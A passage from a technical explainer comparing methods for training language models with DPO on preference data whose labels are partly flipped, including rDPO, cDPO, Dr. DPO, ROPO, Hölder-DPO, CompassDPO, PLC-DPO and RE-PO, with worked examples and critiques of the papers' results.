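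Unbiasedness does not prevent this, because the proof averages over all the ways the labels might have flipped, while a training run uses only one of them. When many pairs show the same pattern, the correct ones offset the flipped ones within that run, but nothing offsets a flipped pair that the model has memorised.

cDPO is better suited to this case, because it pulls every margin above its target back down, although it also weakens the lesson that the pairs share. The choice between the two therefore depends on how much a given model memorises, which the assumed flip rate does not reveal. A short training run limits the damage under rDPO, since the private part of a pair's margin has less time to grow.

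Chowdhury and colleagues note that their construction also works for other losses, including IPO's, where the memorisation problem does not arise. Rearranging the corrected IPO loss again gives a squared distance from a fixed target, but the target rises from 0.5 to 0.5/(1 − 2ε), or 0.625 at ε = 0.1. In the ninety-and-ten example, the shared margin then settles at 0.5, as it would with clean labels. Apart from the overall scale of the loss, raising the target is equivalent to multiplying β by 1 − 2ε. A developer who tunes β for IPO may therefore already be making the correction without specifying an error rate.

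### What the guarantee requires

For rDPO, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error in the learned parameters is, with high probability, at most of the order of

1/(1 − 2ε) · √(d/n),

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of pairs. To match the accuracy of DPO on clean data, rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs, the same factor as in the averaging argument. rDPO thus removes the systematic error that flips cause, but cannot restore the information they destroy.

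The theorem assumes that every label flips independently with the same known probability, below one half, and that the Bradley-Terry model describes the true preferences. The simple form above holds for a log-linear policy, which in practice means training only the last layer of a language model. For a full neural network, the bound contains an extra term that does not shrink as the dataset grows.

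The parameters must also stay within a fixed range, which rules out the runaway margins described above. To turn the bound on parameters into a bound on reward, Chowdhury and colleagues also assume that the starting policy's responses vary in every direction the features can take. If all the responses in the data are polite, for example, no number of labels can show how much people value politeness.

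Even where these conditions hold, the bound is more useful for showing how error scales than for estimating its size. It includes a factor of 1/γ, where γ is a lower limit on the slope of σ over all the margins that the policy class allows. The slope is 0.25 at a margin of 0 but only 0.018 at a margin of 4, so this factor is about 57 for a policy class that allows margins up to 4.

### Why the correction fails near 50%

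rDPO adds the constant ε/(1 − 2ε) to every pair's weight. This constant grows slowly at low flip rates and very fast as ε approaches 0.5. It is 0.125 at ε = 0.1, 0.33 at 0.2, 0.75 at 0.3, 2 at 0.4 and 24.5 at 0.49. The rest of the weight, σ(−m), depends on the model's margin m for the pair and lies between 0 and 1. At ε = 0.4 the constant is therefore at least twice as large as σ(−m), and at 0.49 every pair gets almost the same weight, whatever its margin.

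Chowdhury and colleagues point out that a developer can leave out the division by 1 − 2ε. The minimum stays in the same place, and the variance of the loss for a pair with margin m is ε(1 − ε)m², which is at most m²/4. This prevents very large updates, but the useful signal is still multiplied by 1 − 2ε. Relative to that signal, the random variation from flips is more than six times as large at a flip rate of 40% as at 10%. At exactly 50%, the undivided loss gives every pair a constant weight of one half, and the flipped pairs cancel the correct ones on average.

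### When the assumed rate is wrong

A dataset's flip rate is not known in advance, so ε has to be assumed or estimated. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends values from 0.05 to 0.2, on the grounds that they cover most real annotation noise, but *ROPO* reports rates of 20 to 40%, almost entirely above that range. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) objects that estimating the noise explicitly takes a lot of computation and may miss its complexity.

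In the shared-margin setting, let q be the true flip rate and ε the assumed rate, which may be wrong. rDPO behaves like ordinary DPO on data with a flip rate of (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). For cDPO, the equivalent flip rate is q + ε − 2qε. The table shows the resulting shared margin when everyone agrees on the better response, so all dissenting labels are mistakes.

| Assumed ε | cDPO, 10% flipped | rDPO, 10% flipped | cDPO, 30% flipped | rDPO, 30% flipped |
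|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary DPO) | 2.20 | 2.20 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.05 | 1.82 | 2.83 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 1.52 | no limit | 0.66 | 1.10 |
| 0.2 | 1.05 | no limit | 0.49 | 1.61 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | no limit | 0.32 | no limit |

For rDPO, a guess that is too low corrects only part of the effect of the flipped labels, though the result is still closer to the clean one than DPO's. A guess that is too high makes the equivalent flip rate negative. If 10% of labels are flipped and the developer assumes 20%, 100 pairs still exert a net push of 16.7 towards a larger margin when the shared margin is already enormous, whereas clean pairs would have stopped pushing by then. It is therefore safer with rDPO to assume too few errors than too many. For cDPO, a higher ε always means a smaller margin, so a wrong guess changes the size of the margin but never makes it grow without limit.

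Developers can tune ε like any other setting. Chowdhury and colleagues trained rDPO on the Helpful and Harmless dialogues with ε at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, compared accuracy on held-out pairs, and found 0.1 best. Wu and colleagues' objection to the computation required is weak here, since the search took four training runs and the corrected loss adds almost no computation. The held-out labels also contain errors, but if every label is equally likely to be wrong, these errors lower every model's score without changing the expected ranking.

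However, the best value of ε is not an estimate of the error rate. In the shared-margin case, every value in the table would give the same accuracy, because all the margins are positive. The value that worked best, 0.1, is also well below the 25 to 30% error rate estimated for these dialogues. The asymmetry between guessing too low and too high might explain the gap, as might memorisation, which makes a large ε more harmful.

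Developers cannot work out ε from annotator disagreement either. Suppose 18% of labels favour response B. If 10% of people really prefer B and 10% of all labels were then flipped, the right ε for rDPO is 0.1 and the margin should settle at 2.2. If nobody prefers B, the right ε is 0.18 and the margin should keep growing. A developer who treats all disagreement as error will train the model to ignore any real minority preference.

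### When errors are not uniform

Mistakes in real preference labels are rarely random. *RE-PO*, a competing method for noisy preferences, attributes them to causes such as inconsistent instructions, varying expertise, and careless or adversarial feedback. A single ε therefore corrects some pairs too much and others too little.

Suppose half of the pairs are easy and have no flipped labels, the other half are hard and have 20% flipped, and the model learns one margin for all the pairs in each half. The average flip rate is 10%, so a developer sets ε to 0.1. On the hard half, rDPO behaves like DPO at a flip rate of 12.5%, and its margin settles at 1.95, which is better than DPO's 1.39 but still short of the clean result. On the easy half, the equivalent flip rate is −12.5%, and the margin keeps growing under a steady push that the data don't justify.

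The problem is worse when most labels in a group are wrong. Suppose annotators skim and, in pairs where the better answer is much longer, choose the shorter one 60% of the time. DPO settles at a margin of −0.41, so it learns the wrong preference. With ε = 0.1, rDPO settles at −0.51 and learns it more strongly. The correction amplifies the majority preference in each group, so it helps only where the majority is right. cDPO would weaken the wrong preference, but it would also weaken correct ones elsewhere.

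Luo and colleagues simulated label flips whose probability depended on the features of the responses. When those features had a skewed distribution, the labels pulled DPO's estimate away from the true direction of preference. Adding the same constant to every weight won't reliably correct the direction, because the constant doesn't account for how the errors depend on the features.

One reply is to give each pair its own flip rate. The unbiasedness argument still holds, because the cancellation happens separately for each pair. For example, a platform that records who supplied each label could assign a higher rate to annotators who often contradict their colleagues. But a developer must then estimate many rates instead of one, and an error in any of them has the effects described above for that group of pairs. Using separate rates also gives up much of the method's original appeal, which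 was that nobody had to judge how reliable a particular pair was.

Liu and colleagues raise a different objection, that a global change to the loss does not control how individual pairs shape each batch's update. The constant gap of 0.762 between the flipped and correct weights supports this objection for cDPO and rDPO, though defenders of rDPO could argue that only the average update needs to be right. That reply is weaker for small batches. With sixteen pairs per batch and a flip rate of 10%, about one batch in five contains no flipped pairs and about one in fourteen contains four or more, yet rDPO applies the same correction to both.

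*DPO-PRO* avoids assuming an exact error rate by allowing for uncertainty in the preference probabilities themselves. Its loss is equivalent to DPO with a penalty on overconfidence when the preference signal is weak. This penalty resembles cDPO's penalty on the margin, but depends on the strength of the evidence for each preference.

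## Second view: limit the gradient of any one pair

A developer who cannot tell which labels are wrong can still keep any single pair from having too much influence. When a label contradicts what the model has learned from the rest of the data, either the label or the model may be wrong, and nobody can check every case. Supporters of this view therefore limit how far such a pair can move the model, whichever is wrong.

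Dr. DPO, ROPO, Hölder-DPO and CompassDPO follow this approach. All four use each pair's margin, which DPO already computes, so they need no separate reward model or extra annotation.

### How a few pairs come to dominate a batch

Liu and colleagues, whose CompassDPO first appeared under the name wDPO, call the problem gradient dominance. They measure it by gradient energy, the squared length of the gradient from one pair:

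e = β² σ(−m)² ‖∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected)‖².

They track two measures of how unevenly the pairs in a batch share this energy. The first, the tail energy share, is the fraction held by the top 30% of pairs. The second is the sum of the squares of the pairs' shares, which economists call the Herfindahl-Hirschman index and use to measure market concentration. The index ranges from 1/B, when all B pairs have equal energy, to 1, when a single pair has all of it.

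In the example of ninety correct pairs and ten flipped ones, suppose that every bracketed term has the same length. At the start of training, the tail energy share is 30% and the index is 0.01. When the shared margin reaches 2, the share is 89% and the index is 0.074, about the same index as fourteen pairs with gradients of equal size would give.

Liu and colleagues also derive a lower bound on this concentration. Suppose a fraction η of the batch has margins of −m or below and the rest have margins of m or above. Let κ be the average squared length of the bracketed term in the first group divided by that in the second. The first group's energy is then at least

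κ · e^(2m) · η / (1 − η)

times the second group's. With η at 0.1 and κ at 1, the contradicted tenth of the batch has more than half the energy once m exceeds 1.1.

However, energy overstates these pairs' effect on the model because it squares each contribution and ignores its direction. At the margin of 2.2 where the example settles, the flipped pairs have 90% of the energy but only half the total weight, and the two groups cancel exactly, so the update is zero.

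Liu and colleagues report that energy stays more evenly spread under CompassDPO. Part of this improvement is automatic because they compute the energy from losses the method has already reduced.

### Why clipping the batch gradient does not help

Developers commonly clip the gradient of the whole batch, scaling it down whenever its length exceeds a fixed maximum. This can stop one extreme batch from outweighing the others, but it multiplies every pair's contribution by the same factor, so it cannot change the balance within a batch. At a shared margin of 2, the ninety correct pairs contribute 10.7 and the ten flipped pairs 8.8. If clipping halves the update, these become 5.4 and 4.4, so the flipped pairs keep their 45% share and the update still points the same way.

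Clipping each pair's gradient before adding them up does change the balance between correct and flipped pairs. If the maximum corresponds to a weight of 0.2, the correct pairs stay at 0.119, while the flipped pairs drop from 0.881 to 0.2 and their share falls to 16%. Clipping also limits pairs with an unusually long bracketed term, but it requires a separate gradient for every pair, whereas ordinary training computes only the sum.

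The four methods avoid that overhead by changing the loss. Wu and colleagues say Dr. DPO takes one extra line of code, and Liu and colleagues found that CompassDPO's training times differed from DPO's by no more than 12 seconds in runs of about 22 and 47 minutes. But a limit based on the margin does not control the bracketed term. If two pairs in a batch have the same margin but one has a bracketed term ten times as long, that pair has ten times the influence under all four methods. Liu and colleagues use gradient lengths to identify the problem, but their method adjusts losses.

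### Reducing the weight of contradicted pairs

Wu and colleagues replace the average DPO loss with

L = −β′ log mean[σ(m)^(1/β′)].

This is a log-mean-exp, since σ(m)^(1/β′) is the exponential of log σ(m)/β′. Differentiating it multiplies DPO's gradient weight by a second factor:

weight = σ(−m) · σ(m)^(1/β′) / mean[σ(m)^(1/β′)].

The first factor rises as the model disagrees more strongly with the label, and the second falls. At the default setting, β′ = 1, their product is proportional to σ(m)σ(−m), which is the same for a margin of +2 as for −2. The ten flipped pairs therefore have 10% of the total weight whatever size of margin the pairs share, compared with 45% under DPO at a margin of 2.

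A smaller β′ discounts contradicted pairs more heavily. At a shared margin of 2, the flipped pairs' share is 23% with β′ = 2 and 1.5% with β′ = 0.5. Wu and colleagues illustrate the effect with two pairs whose labels have log-probabilities of −0.1 and −1. With β′ = 0.1, the second factor is about 2 for the first pair and 0 for the other. With the default β′ = 1, the factors are 1.42 and 0.58.

Dr. DPO, short for "distributionally robustifying" DPO, trains on a best-case reweighting of the pairs, although Wu and colleagues describe it as the worst case. Among all reweightings within a certain distance of the original data, the formula uses the one that makes the recorded labels most probable. A true worst case would put more weight on the contradicted pairs, including the flipped ones.

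ROPO adds a bounded term to the DPO loss:

L = [4α / (1 + α)²] · [−log σ(m) + α σ(−m)].

The corresponding gradient weight is

[4α / (1 + α)²] · σ(−m) · [1 + α σ(m)].

The constant in front sets the largest possible weight to 1, which occurs at a margin of about −0.14, where the model is almost undecided. As the margin becomes very negative, the weight falls towards 4α/(1 + α)², which is about a quarter at α = 14, the setting used in the main experiments. The suppressed pairs are therefore those that the model firmly ranks against their labels, although *ROPO* describes them as uncertain.

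Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, propose Hölder-DPO. They observe that minimising the DPO loss amounts to minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is sensitive to contaminated data. They replace it with a divergence from robust statistics, which gives each pair the loss

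L = −(1 + γ) σ(m)^γ + γ σ(m)^(1+γ).

Its gradient weight is γ(1 + γ) σ(m)^γ σ(−m)². At the default γ = 2, this weight is also the same for margins of +2 and −2.

The table gives each method's weight as a percentage of its weight at a margin of 0, then its results in the ninety-and-ten example. The weights for Dr. DPO are calculated with the batch mean held fixed.

| Method | Weight at +2 | Weight at −2 | Weight at −4 | Limit for very negative margins | Flipped pairs' share at s = 2 | Where the shared margin settles |
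|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24% | 176% | 196% | 200% | 45% | 2.2 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 42% | 42% | 7% | 0 | 10% | no finite limit |
| ROPO, α = 14 | 40% | 59% | 31% | 25% | 14% | 4.8 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 1 | 10% | 74% | 14% | 0 | 45% | 2.2 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | 18% | 18% | 0.5% | 0 | 10% | no finite limit |

Reducing the influence of contradicted pairs increases the relative influence of ambiguous ones. Dr. DPO at β′ = 1, ROPO, and Hölder-DPO at γ = 2 give the largest weights to pairs with margins at or near 0, where the responses may be too close for the label to mean much.

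These methods also turn majorities into near-certainties. If the ten dissenting labels reflect a real minority preference, the right margin is 2.2, but Dr. DPO at its default keeps pushing the margin up without limit, as it would with a 60 to 40 split. ROPO settles at 4.8, which implies that 99% of people agree when only 90% do. The ROPO paper proves that its added term, used alone, has an optimum at which every preference probability is 0 or 1. ROPO keeps some of the DPO loss, partly because softer probabilities might avoid discrimination against minorities. Fujisawa and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their approach treats the majority opinion as the target, which they call inappropriate for tasks such as deliberative dialogue.

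### What makes a loss redescending

Statisticians call a loss redescending if the influence of a data point returns to zero as the point becomes more extreme. For preference data, the extreme case is a flipped pair whose margin falls without limit as the model becomes more confident in the opposite ranking. DPO's weight on the pair then approaches 1. The pair's influence is bounded if the bracketed term is, but it doesn't return to zero.

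Fujisawa and colleagues test this with the influence function, the rate at which the trained parameters change when an infinitesimal share of flipped pairs enters the data. They prove that Hölder-DPO is redescending if the gradients of the log-probabilities stay bounded. They also claim that no earlier method, including DPO, IPO, cDPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO, has this property.

That claim does not fit Dr. DPO's published gradient. As a flipped pair's margin falls, σ(m)^(1/β′) goes to zero and σ(−m) approaches 1, so their product goes to zero for every finite β′. Dividing by the batch mean does not prevent this, because the mean stays positive as long as the batch contains pairs whose labels are plausible under the model. Fujisawa and colleagues derive the factor σ(m)^γ σ(−m) for Hölder-DPO's influence function, which has the same form as Dr. DPO's weight when γ = 1/β′. Yet they plot Dr. DPO's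 weight as levelling off at the same non-zero value as DPO's.

By the same test, the exact flipped-label loss that Chowdhury and colleagues derived and rejected is redescending, because its weight also falls to zero. Hölder-DPO is therefore not the first redescending loss for preference pairs. ROPO is not redescending, because its weight never falls below a positive minimum.

Dr. DPO's protection depends on the other pairs in the batch. If a batch contains a single pair, the second factor equals 1 and the update is the same as DPO's. If every pair in the batch is strongly contradicted, the mean falls along with the individual terms, and the weights stay high. Hölder-DPO doesn't have this weakness because its weight depends only on the pair's own margin.

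A loss can also be redescending and still leave flipped pairs with a large share of the update, as the table's row for γ = 1 shows. There, up to a constant, Hölder-DPO's loss is (1 − σ(m))², the squared error of the predicted probability. The weight of an extreme pair falls to zero, but the weights of correctly learned pairs fall even faster. At any shared margin, the flipped pairs have the same share as under DPO, and the margin settles at the same 2.2. The share falls to 10% only at γ = 2, and lower at larger values.

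The extra factor of σ(−m) arises because Fujisawa and colleagues estimate the divergence's integral over all possible data by averaging over the training pairs. They call this approximation coarse.

Their experiments fit the calculation. They trained GPT2-large, an older language model, to write positive film reviews from pairs with 40% of the labels flipped. The average reward was 0.898 at γ = 1, 0.942 at γ = 2 and 0.956 at γ = 6. The relative weights of agreeing and contradicted pairs are a plausible cause of these differences, which redescending can't explain because all three settings have that property.

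### Filtering in rounds and estimating the error rate

Giving flipped pairs a lower weight still leaves them in the dataset, so ROPO alternates between training and filtering, dropping the 20% of pairs with the highest loss before the next round. The method starts from a more general problem, in which each pair has an adjustable weight between 0 and 1 and the weights must add up to a fixed total. *ROPO* proves that minimising the weighted loss gives the lowest-loss pairs a weight of 1 and the rest 0, which is the same as filtering.

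The filter works only if flipped pairs have higher losses than correct ones before training has finished. Suppose that people prefer the better response 60% of the time and that 30% of labels are flipped. According to *ROPO*, the DPO loss is reliably higher for a flipped pair than for a correct one only when the model's preference probabilities are within 4 percentage points of their final values. For ROPO's added term, they need only be within 50 points, because the final probabilities under that term are 0 and 1.

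In an experiment with Llama-2-7B on summaries of Reddit posts, 60% of the pairs in the fifth with the highest ROPO loss were flipped, compared with about 34% in the fifth with the highest DPO loss. Filtering out the fifth with the highest ROPO loss would remove 12 flipped pairs and 8 correct ones from every 100.

ROPO generates three new responses to each discarded prompt so that the prompt isn't lost. It pairs each new response with both original responses, always labelling the new one as rejected, and keeps the pair with the lowest loss. About a fifth of the next round's pairs would then have the model's own output as the rejected response, which risks over-representing one kind of rejected response.

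Mistral-7B's win rates on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, show what each step contributed.

| Training method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| ROPO's loss alone | 89.2% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| With filtering | 89.4% | 88.2% | 88.1% |
| With filtering and new responses | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

Changing the loss achieved more than filtering, although the paper calls filtering the most effective component. With 40% of labels flipped, ROPO's loss added 3.7 points to the win rate and the filter added another 1.7. The new responses helped most without added flips and slightly reduced the win rate at 40%. Without added flips, ROPO's loss alone was 1.4 points worse than DPO. This may be because it suppresses useful pairs, but the DPO figure comes from a previously published model, so other differences in training could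 also explain the gap.

The filter always removes a fixed 20%, whatever the actual error rate. Fujisawa and colleagues instead estimate the share of bad labels from the trained Hölder-DPO model. If p = σ(m) is the probability that the model assigns to each recorded label, their estimate simplifies to

ε̂ = 1 − mean(p) · mean(p^γ) / mean(p^(1+γ)),

with negative values set to zero. The formula measures how much p varies between pairs. If every label has the same probability, the estimate is 0. If correct labels all have the same high probability and flipped labels have a probability of 0, it equals the flip rate exactly. In the ninety-and-ten example at a shared margin of 2, with γ = 2, it gives 8.5%, close to the true 10%.

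But p also varies when some pairs are ambiguous. Suppose no labels are flipped, and the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to half the labels and 0.5 to the rest because those responses are equally good. The formula still gives 13%. Fujisawa and colleagues assume that a well-trained model gives flipped labels a negligible probability, which cannot hold when the two responses are nearly equally good.

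In the film-review experiment, the estimate was accurate up to a true flip rate of 20%, then began to level off. At a true rate of 40%, the estimate was 24% with the default γ = 2, 41% with γ = 6 and 44% with γ = 8. Choosing the γ that gives an accurate estimate would require already knowing the flip rate. The method was better at identifying individual flips. With the default setting, 93% of the pairs it marked as flipped really were.

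The estimated error rate in the original Helpful and Harmless dialogues was about 25%, in line with other estimates. When Fujisawa and colleagues inspected the marked pairs, they often found harmful requests to which both responses gave the information the user had asked for, so many of these pairs may be ambiguous rather than flipped. Removing the marked pairs still raised the win rate of every method they tested, and ordinary DPO trained on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO trained on the original data.

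### CompassDPO's two limits

CompassDPO limits each pair's influence relative to the rest of its batch. Its first step, directional control, mixes the DPO loss with the loss for the reversed label:

L_mix = −(1 − w) log σ(m) − w log σ(−m).

This is the cDPO loss with a separate ε, written w, for each pair, so the gradient weight is σ(−m) − w. To choose w, Liu and colleagues calculate how much reversing the label would lower the loss. The reduction equals −m, so only pairs with negative margins can receive a nonzero w. The sparsemax function converts these reductions into shares that add up to 1, setting the smaller ones to zero. Each share is then multiplied by a batch-wide budget to give w, which may not exceed 1. The budget allows an average w of up to 0.3.

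Although Liu and colleagues call this soft mixing, it can reverse a label completely. In a batch of ninety correct and ten flipped pairs at a shared margin of 2, the ten flipped pairs split a budget of 30 equally. Each would get a w of 3, but w is capped at 1, so all ten labels are fully reversed. The net push is then 11.9, the same as with 100 correct labels. If the ten labels had expressed a real minority preference, CompassDPO would have reversed them too.

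Negative margins mean little before the model has learned anything, so CompassDPO starts directional control only after 30% of the training steps. When Liu and colleagues removed this delay, CompassDPO could do worse than DPO. Results were stable with delays between 10% and 40%. They also placed all the flipped pairs in the initial period, when directional control is off. This hurt performance more than spreading them out, but CompassDPO still beat DPO at every flip rate they tested.

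In a run with Llama-3.2-3B, directional control affected 1,469 of about 27,000 pairs. A separate reward model scored the rejected response higher in 90% of the affected pairs. Liu and colleagues do not give the corresponding figure for the unaffected pairs, so it is hard to say how selective the method was.

The second step, magnitude control, reduces the highest remaining losses. The threshold τ is the 0.7 quantile of the batch's losses, so up to 30% of the pairs lie above it. Soft winsorization pulls each of these losses towards the threshold:

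L_win = (1 − λ) L_mix + λτ.

The cap weight λ is ρB times the pair's share of the total excess above τ, up to 1, where B is the batch size. The strength ρ ranges from 0.02 to 0.5 and is higher when more of the batch has low or negative margins. If training treats τ and λ as constants when it computes the gradient, the pair keeps a fraction 1 − λ of its original gradient.

For the same ρ, the limit is stricter when the excess is concentrated in fewer pairs. If thirty pairs in a batch of 100 exceed the threshold equally and ρ is 0.17, λ is 0.57 and each of those pairs keeps 43% of its gradient. In the ninety-and-ten example, with directional control off and a shared margin of 2, ρ is also 0.17, but only ten pairs share the excess, so their λ reaches the maximum of 1 and they contribute no gradient.

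Liu and colleagues tested each control separately on Pythia-2.8B. Both improved on DPO, but magnitude control helped more, and combining them worked best. In their main results for this model, an automated judge rated the responses safer than the dataset's chosen responses 44% of the time after DPO and 60% after full CompassDPO. The ablation suggests that reducing the influence of contradicted pairs matters more than guessing which labels to reverse. Because the gain appeared without any added flips, the ablation does not show whether the reduction worked by limiting the effect of flipped pairs or by changing how quickly the model learned from the others.

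CompassDPO did not need precisely tuned settings. Even a directional budget of 0.05 helped, and performance stayed stable up to 0.4, then fell. Performance also held over a wide range of maximum values for ρ, but very strong limits made it worse. Setting the threshold at a low quantile suppressed too much of the training signal, while a very high quantile missed some of the dominant pairs. Liu and colleagues tested these settings on one small model, using the same test data as their main comparison, so their chosen settings may make CompassDPO look slightly better than it would on new data.

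With Llama-3.2-3B, CompassDPO beat DPO at every batch size they tried. They warn, though, that very small batches may give unreliable statistics.

### Correct pairs that the model finds hard

These limits also suppress correct pairs that the model has trouble learning. Suppose most pairs teach the model to prefer confident answers, but a tenth correctly favour a cautious answer because the confident one is false. Like flipped pairs, these exceptions have negative margins because they go against the preference the model learned from the other pairs.

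DPO gives the exceptions increasing weight until the model learns what distinguishes them. At a shared margin of 4, an exception has a weight of 0.98 under DPO and 0.02 under Dr. DPO with β′ = 1. Hölder-DPO with γ = 2 leaves it with 0.5% of its initial weight. Under either of these methods, the model may never learn the exception if it learns the shared lesson first. For a flipped pair, the same reduction helps because it prevents the model from memorising the error.

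Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many contradicted pairs are wrong. In the ROPO experiment, 40% of the highest-loss pairs were correct, even though the researchers had added random flips. A floor like ROPO's is a compromise, since correct exceptions and flipped pairs both keep at least a quarter of their initial weight.

Liu and colleagues examined the objection by comparing CompassDPO with a version that removes the high-loss pairs from the update entirely. With Llama-3.2-3B, removal slightly improved some safety scores, but it lowered scores on tests of knowledge and conversation and made the model refuse more harmless requests. The high-loss pairs therefore contained useful information, and reducing their influence preserved more of it than removing them did. This only partly answers the objection, because CompassDPO can also remove a pair's influence completely when the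 pair's loss is far enough above the others in the batch.

Models trained with the softer limits, CompassDPO and Dr. DPO, also refused more harmless requests than the DPO model, and Dr. DPO refused the most. This would be expected if the limits strengthened a general lesson about refusing at the expense of its exceptions. But Liu and colleagues trained all three on labels that favoured the safer response, so the two robust methods may instead have learned that preference more thoroughly.

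## Third view: find the wrong pairs, then reverse or drop them

Limiting the gradient of a flipped pair reduces the harm it does, but it also wastes useful information, since only the pair's label is wrong. A developer who recognises the flip can swap the labels to correct the pair. Supporters of the third view therefore prefer finding the errors to weakening every pair that conflicts with the model.

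By the averaging argument, 1,000 pairs with 30% of labels flipped are worth about 160 clean ones. Dropping every flipped pair would leave 700 clean pairs, and reversing them would restore all 1,000.

Those figures apply only if detection is perfect. A real detector gives at best a probability q that a label is wrong. Keeping such a pair then contributes 1 − 2q to the shared lesson on average, dropping it contributes nothing, and reversing it contributes 2q − 1. Reversing therefore helps only when the label is more likely wrong than right. Dropping makes sense near q = 0.5, where a pair adds random variation and hardly any signal. A filter like ROPO's, which discards the pairs with the highest losses, misses the signal it could have gained by reversing pairs whose labels are very likely wrong.

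### How PLC-DPO treats a pair

*PLC-DPO*, from August 2026, assigns each pair a mixture of three states. In the clean state the label is right, in the flip state it is the wrong way round, and in the tie state it says too little to justify a strong preference. The only evidence is the pair's margin m, compared with the margins of other recent pairs:

z = (m − μ) / s.

Here μ and s are a running mean and standard deviation. After each batch, the running mean keeps 98% of its old value and takes 2% from the new batch, and the running variance changes in the same way. Each state then gets a score:

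- clean: log a_clean + z/0.55
- flip: log a_flip − z/0.55
- tie: log a_tie − |z|/1.15

The constants a are starting weights. A softmax exponentiates the three scores and divides each result by the total, giving weights q_clean, q_flip and q_tie that add up to 1. The gradient calculation treats these weights as fixed, so the model cannot lower its loss by changing a pair's state.

Each state has its own loss. The clean state uses the DPO loss, and the flip state uses the DPO loss for the reversed label. The tie loss, log(1 + e^|m|), pulls the margin towards 0 from either side. PLC-DPO averages the three losses using the q weights, then mixes the result with ordinary DPO:

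L = (1 − γC) L_DPO + γC L_PLC.

The confidence gate C is ((q_max − 1/3) / (2/3))^0.8, where q_max is the largest of the three weights. C is 0 when the states are equally likely and 1 when one of them is certain. The strength γ is 0 during the warm-up, which is the first 7% of training, and then rises to at most 0.85.

For example, a pair with a margin of −0.45 has z = −1.5 when the running mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The paper does not give its starting weights, so this example uses assumed values of 0.8 for clean and 0.1 each for flip and tie. The scores for clean, flip and tie are then −2.95, 0.42 and −3.61, which give weights of 0.03, 0.95 and 0.02. The gate is 0.94, and at full strength the corrected loss makes up 80% of the mixture.

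PLC-DPO's gradient weight is σ(−m) − γC q_flip when the margin m is negative, and σ(−m) − γC (q_flip + q_tie) when it is positive. CompassDPO's weight has the same form. In the example, PLC-DPO's weight is 0.61 − 0.76 = −0.15, so training pushes the model against the pair's recorded label, about a quarter as strongly as DPO would push it towards that label. The table adds two more pairs under the same assumptions.

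| Margin | z | q_clean | q_flip | q_tie | DPO weight | PLC-DPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.80 | +1.0 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| +0.05 | −0.5 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| −0.45 | −1.5 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.61 | −0.15 |

Because PLC-DPO measures margins against the running mean, it can reverse a pair even when the model agrees with its label. If training goes well and the mean rises to 1, a pair with a margin of +0.25 has z = −1.5 and is reversed with a weight of −0.34, only because the model agrees with it less than with most others. If margins followed a bell curve, the assumed starting weights would make "flip" the leading state for about 28% of pairs, however few labels were wrong. In a run with 5% of labels flipped, "flip" was the leading state for 26% of pairs, though errors already in the data may account for some of those.

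### What the ablation supports

The PLC-DPO paper tests the method with one component removed at a time, using Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, and data with no added label flips. A reward model compared each version's responses with those of ordinary DPO, so a 50% win rate means no improvement.

| Version | Average win rate against DPO |
|---|---|
| Full PLC-DPO | 58.97% |
| Without the tie state | 57.56% |
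| Without the running mean and deviation | 57.52% |
| Lower weights for doubtful pairs, no reversal or tie loss | 53.42% |
| Without the flip state | 51.62% |
| Without the warm-up and gate | 48.93% |

These results are the most direct evidence for the third view. Reducing the influence of doubtful pairs achieved a little over a third of the full method's gain, and removing the flip state lowered performance by more than seven points. Correcting pairs too early or too confidently gave worse results than leaving them uncorrected.

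The average covers only four test sets, which the researchers chose because the trend was clearest there. It leaves out MT-Bench and the Helpful and Harmless dialogues, where the full method lost to DPO with this model (42.5% and 45.8%, respectively). The differences of about 1.4 points for the tie state and the running statistics are also too small to interpret, because runs with different random seeds varied by about that much on two of the test sets and by seven points on a third.

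The last row removes the warm-up and the gate together. In a separate test with the larger Qwen2.5-7B, removing only the warm-up gave 57.9%, compared with 58.3% for the default settings, so the gate may matter more.

### Ties

To test the tie state, the researchers replaced up to 30% of the training pairs with pairs whose responses had identical scores, and chose the "preferred" response in each at random. PLC-DPO's lead over DPO trained on the same data dipped slightly at 10% added ties, but grew overall from 8.3 points with none to 18.5 points at 30%.

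The tie state itself seems to contribute little to the improvement. When the researchers scored the 30% dataset with a model trained on the original data, q_tie averaged 0.094 on the added ties and 0.084 on the other pairs, and it separated the two groups less well than q_flip did. q_tie also varied little on MultiPref, a dataset with several human labels per pair. Its average rose only from 0.081 when annotators were unanimous to 0.100 when most of them chose a tie.

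A pair's update shrinks when q_clean and q_flip are similar, even if q_tie is not high, because their losses push in opposite directions and largely cancel. In the run with 5% added ties, the gap between q_clean and q_flip was 4.5 times smaller on the ties than on the other pairs. PLC-DPO can therefore handle ambiguous pairs reasonably well without identifying them as ties.

### Using the annotator's record

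A margin is weak evidence about a single label, but someone who has labelled hundreds of pairs leaves a record. *RE-PO*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, combines the two sources. It gives each annotator a reliability η, the share of their labels that are correct, and calculates the probability w that a given label is right:

w = η σ(m) / [η σ(m) + (1 − η) σ(−m)].

At a margin of −2, a label from an annotator with a reliability of 0.9 still has a 55% chance of being correct. The chance rises to 93% at a reliability of 0.99 and falls to 17% at 0.6.

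Neither the reliabilities nor the correct labels are known at the start, so RE-PO estimates them alternately using expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical procedure. The first step computes w for every label in the batch from the current model and reliabilities. The second step trains the model on a mixture of the DPO loss, weighted by w, and the reversed loss, weighted by 1 − w. It also moves each annotator's η a tenth of the way towards the average w of their labels in the batch.

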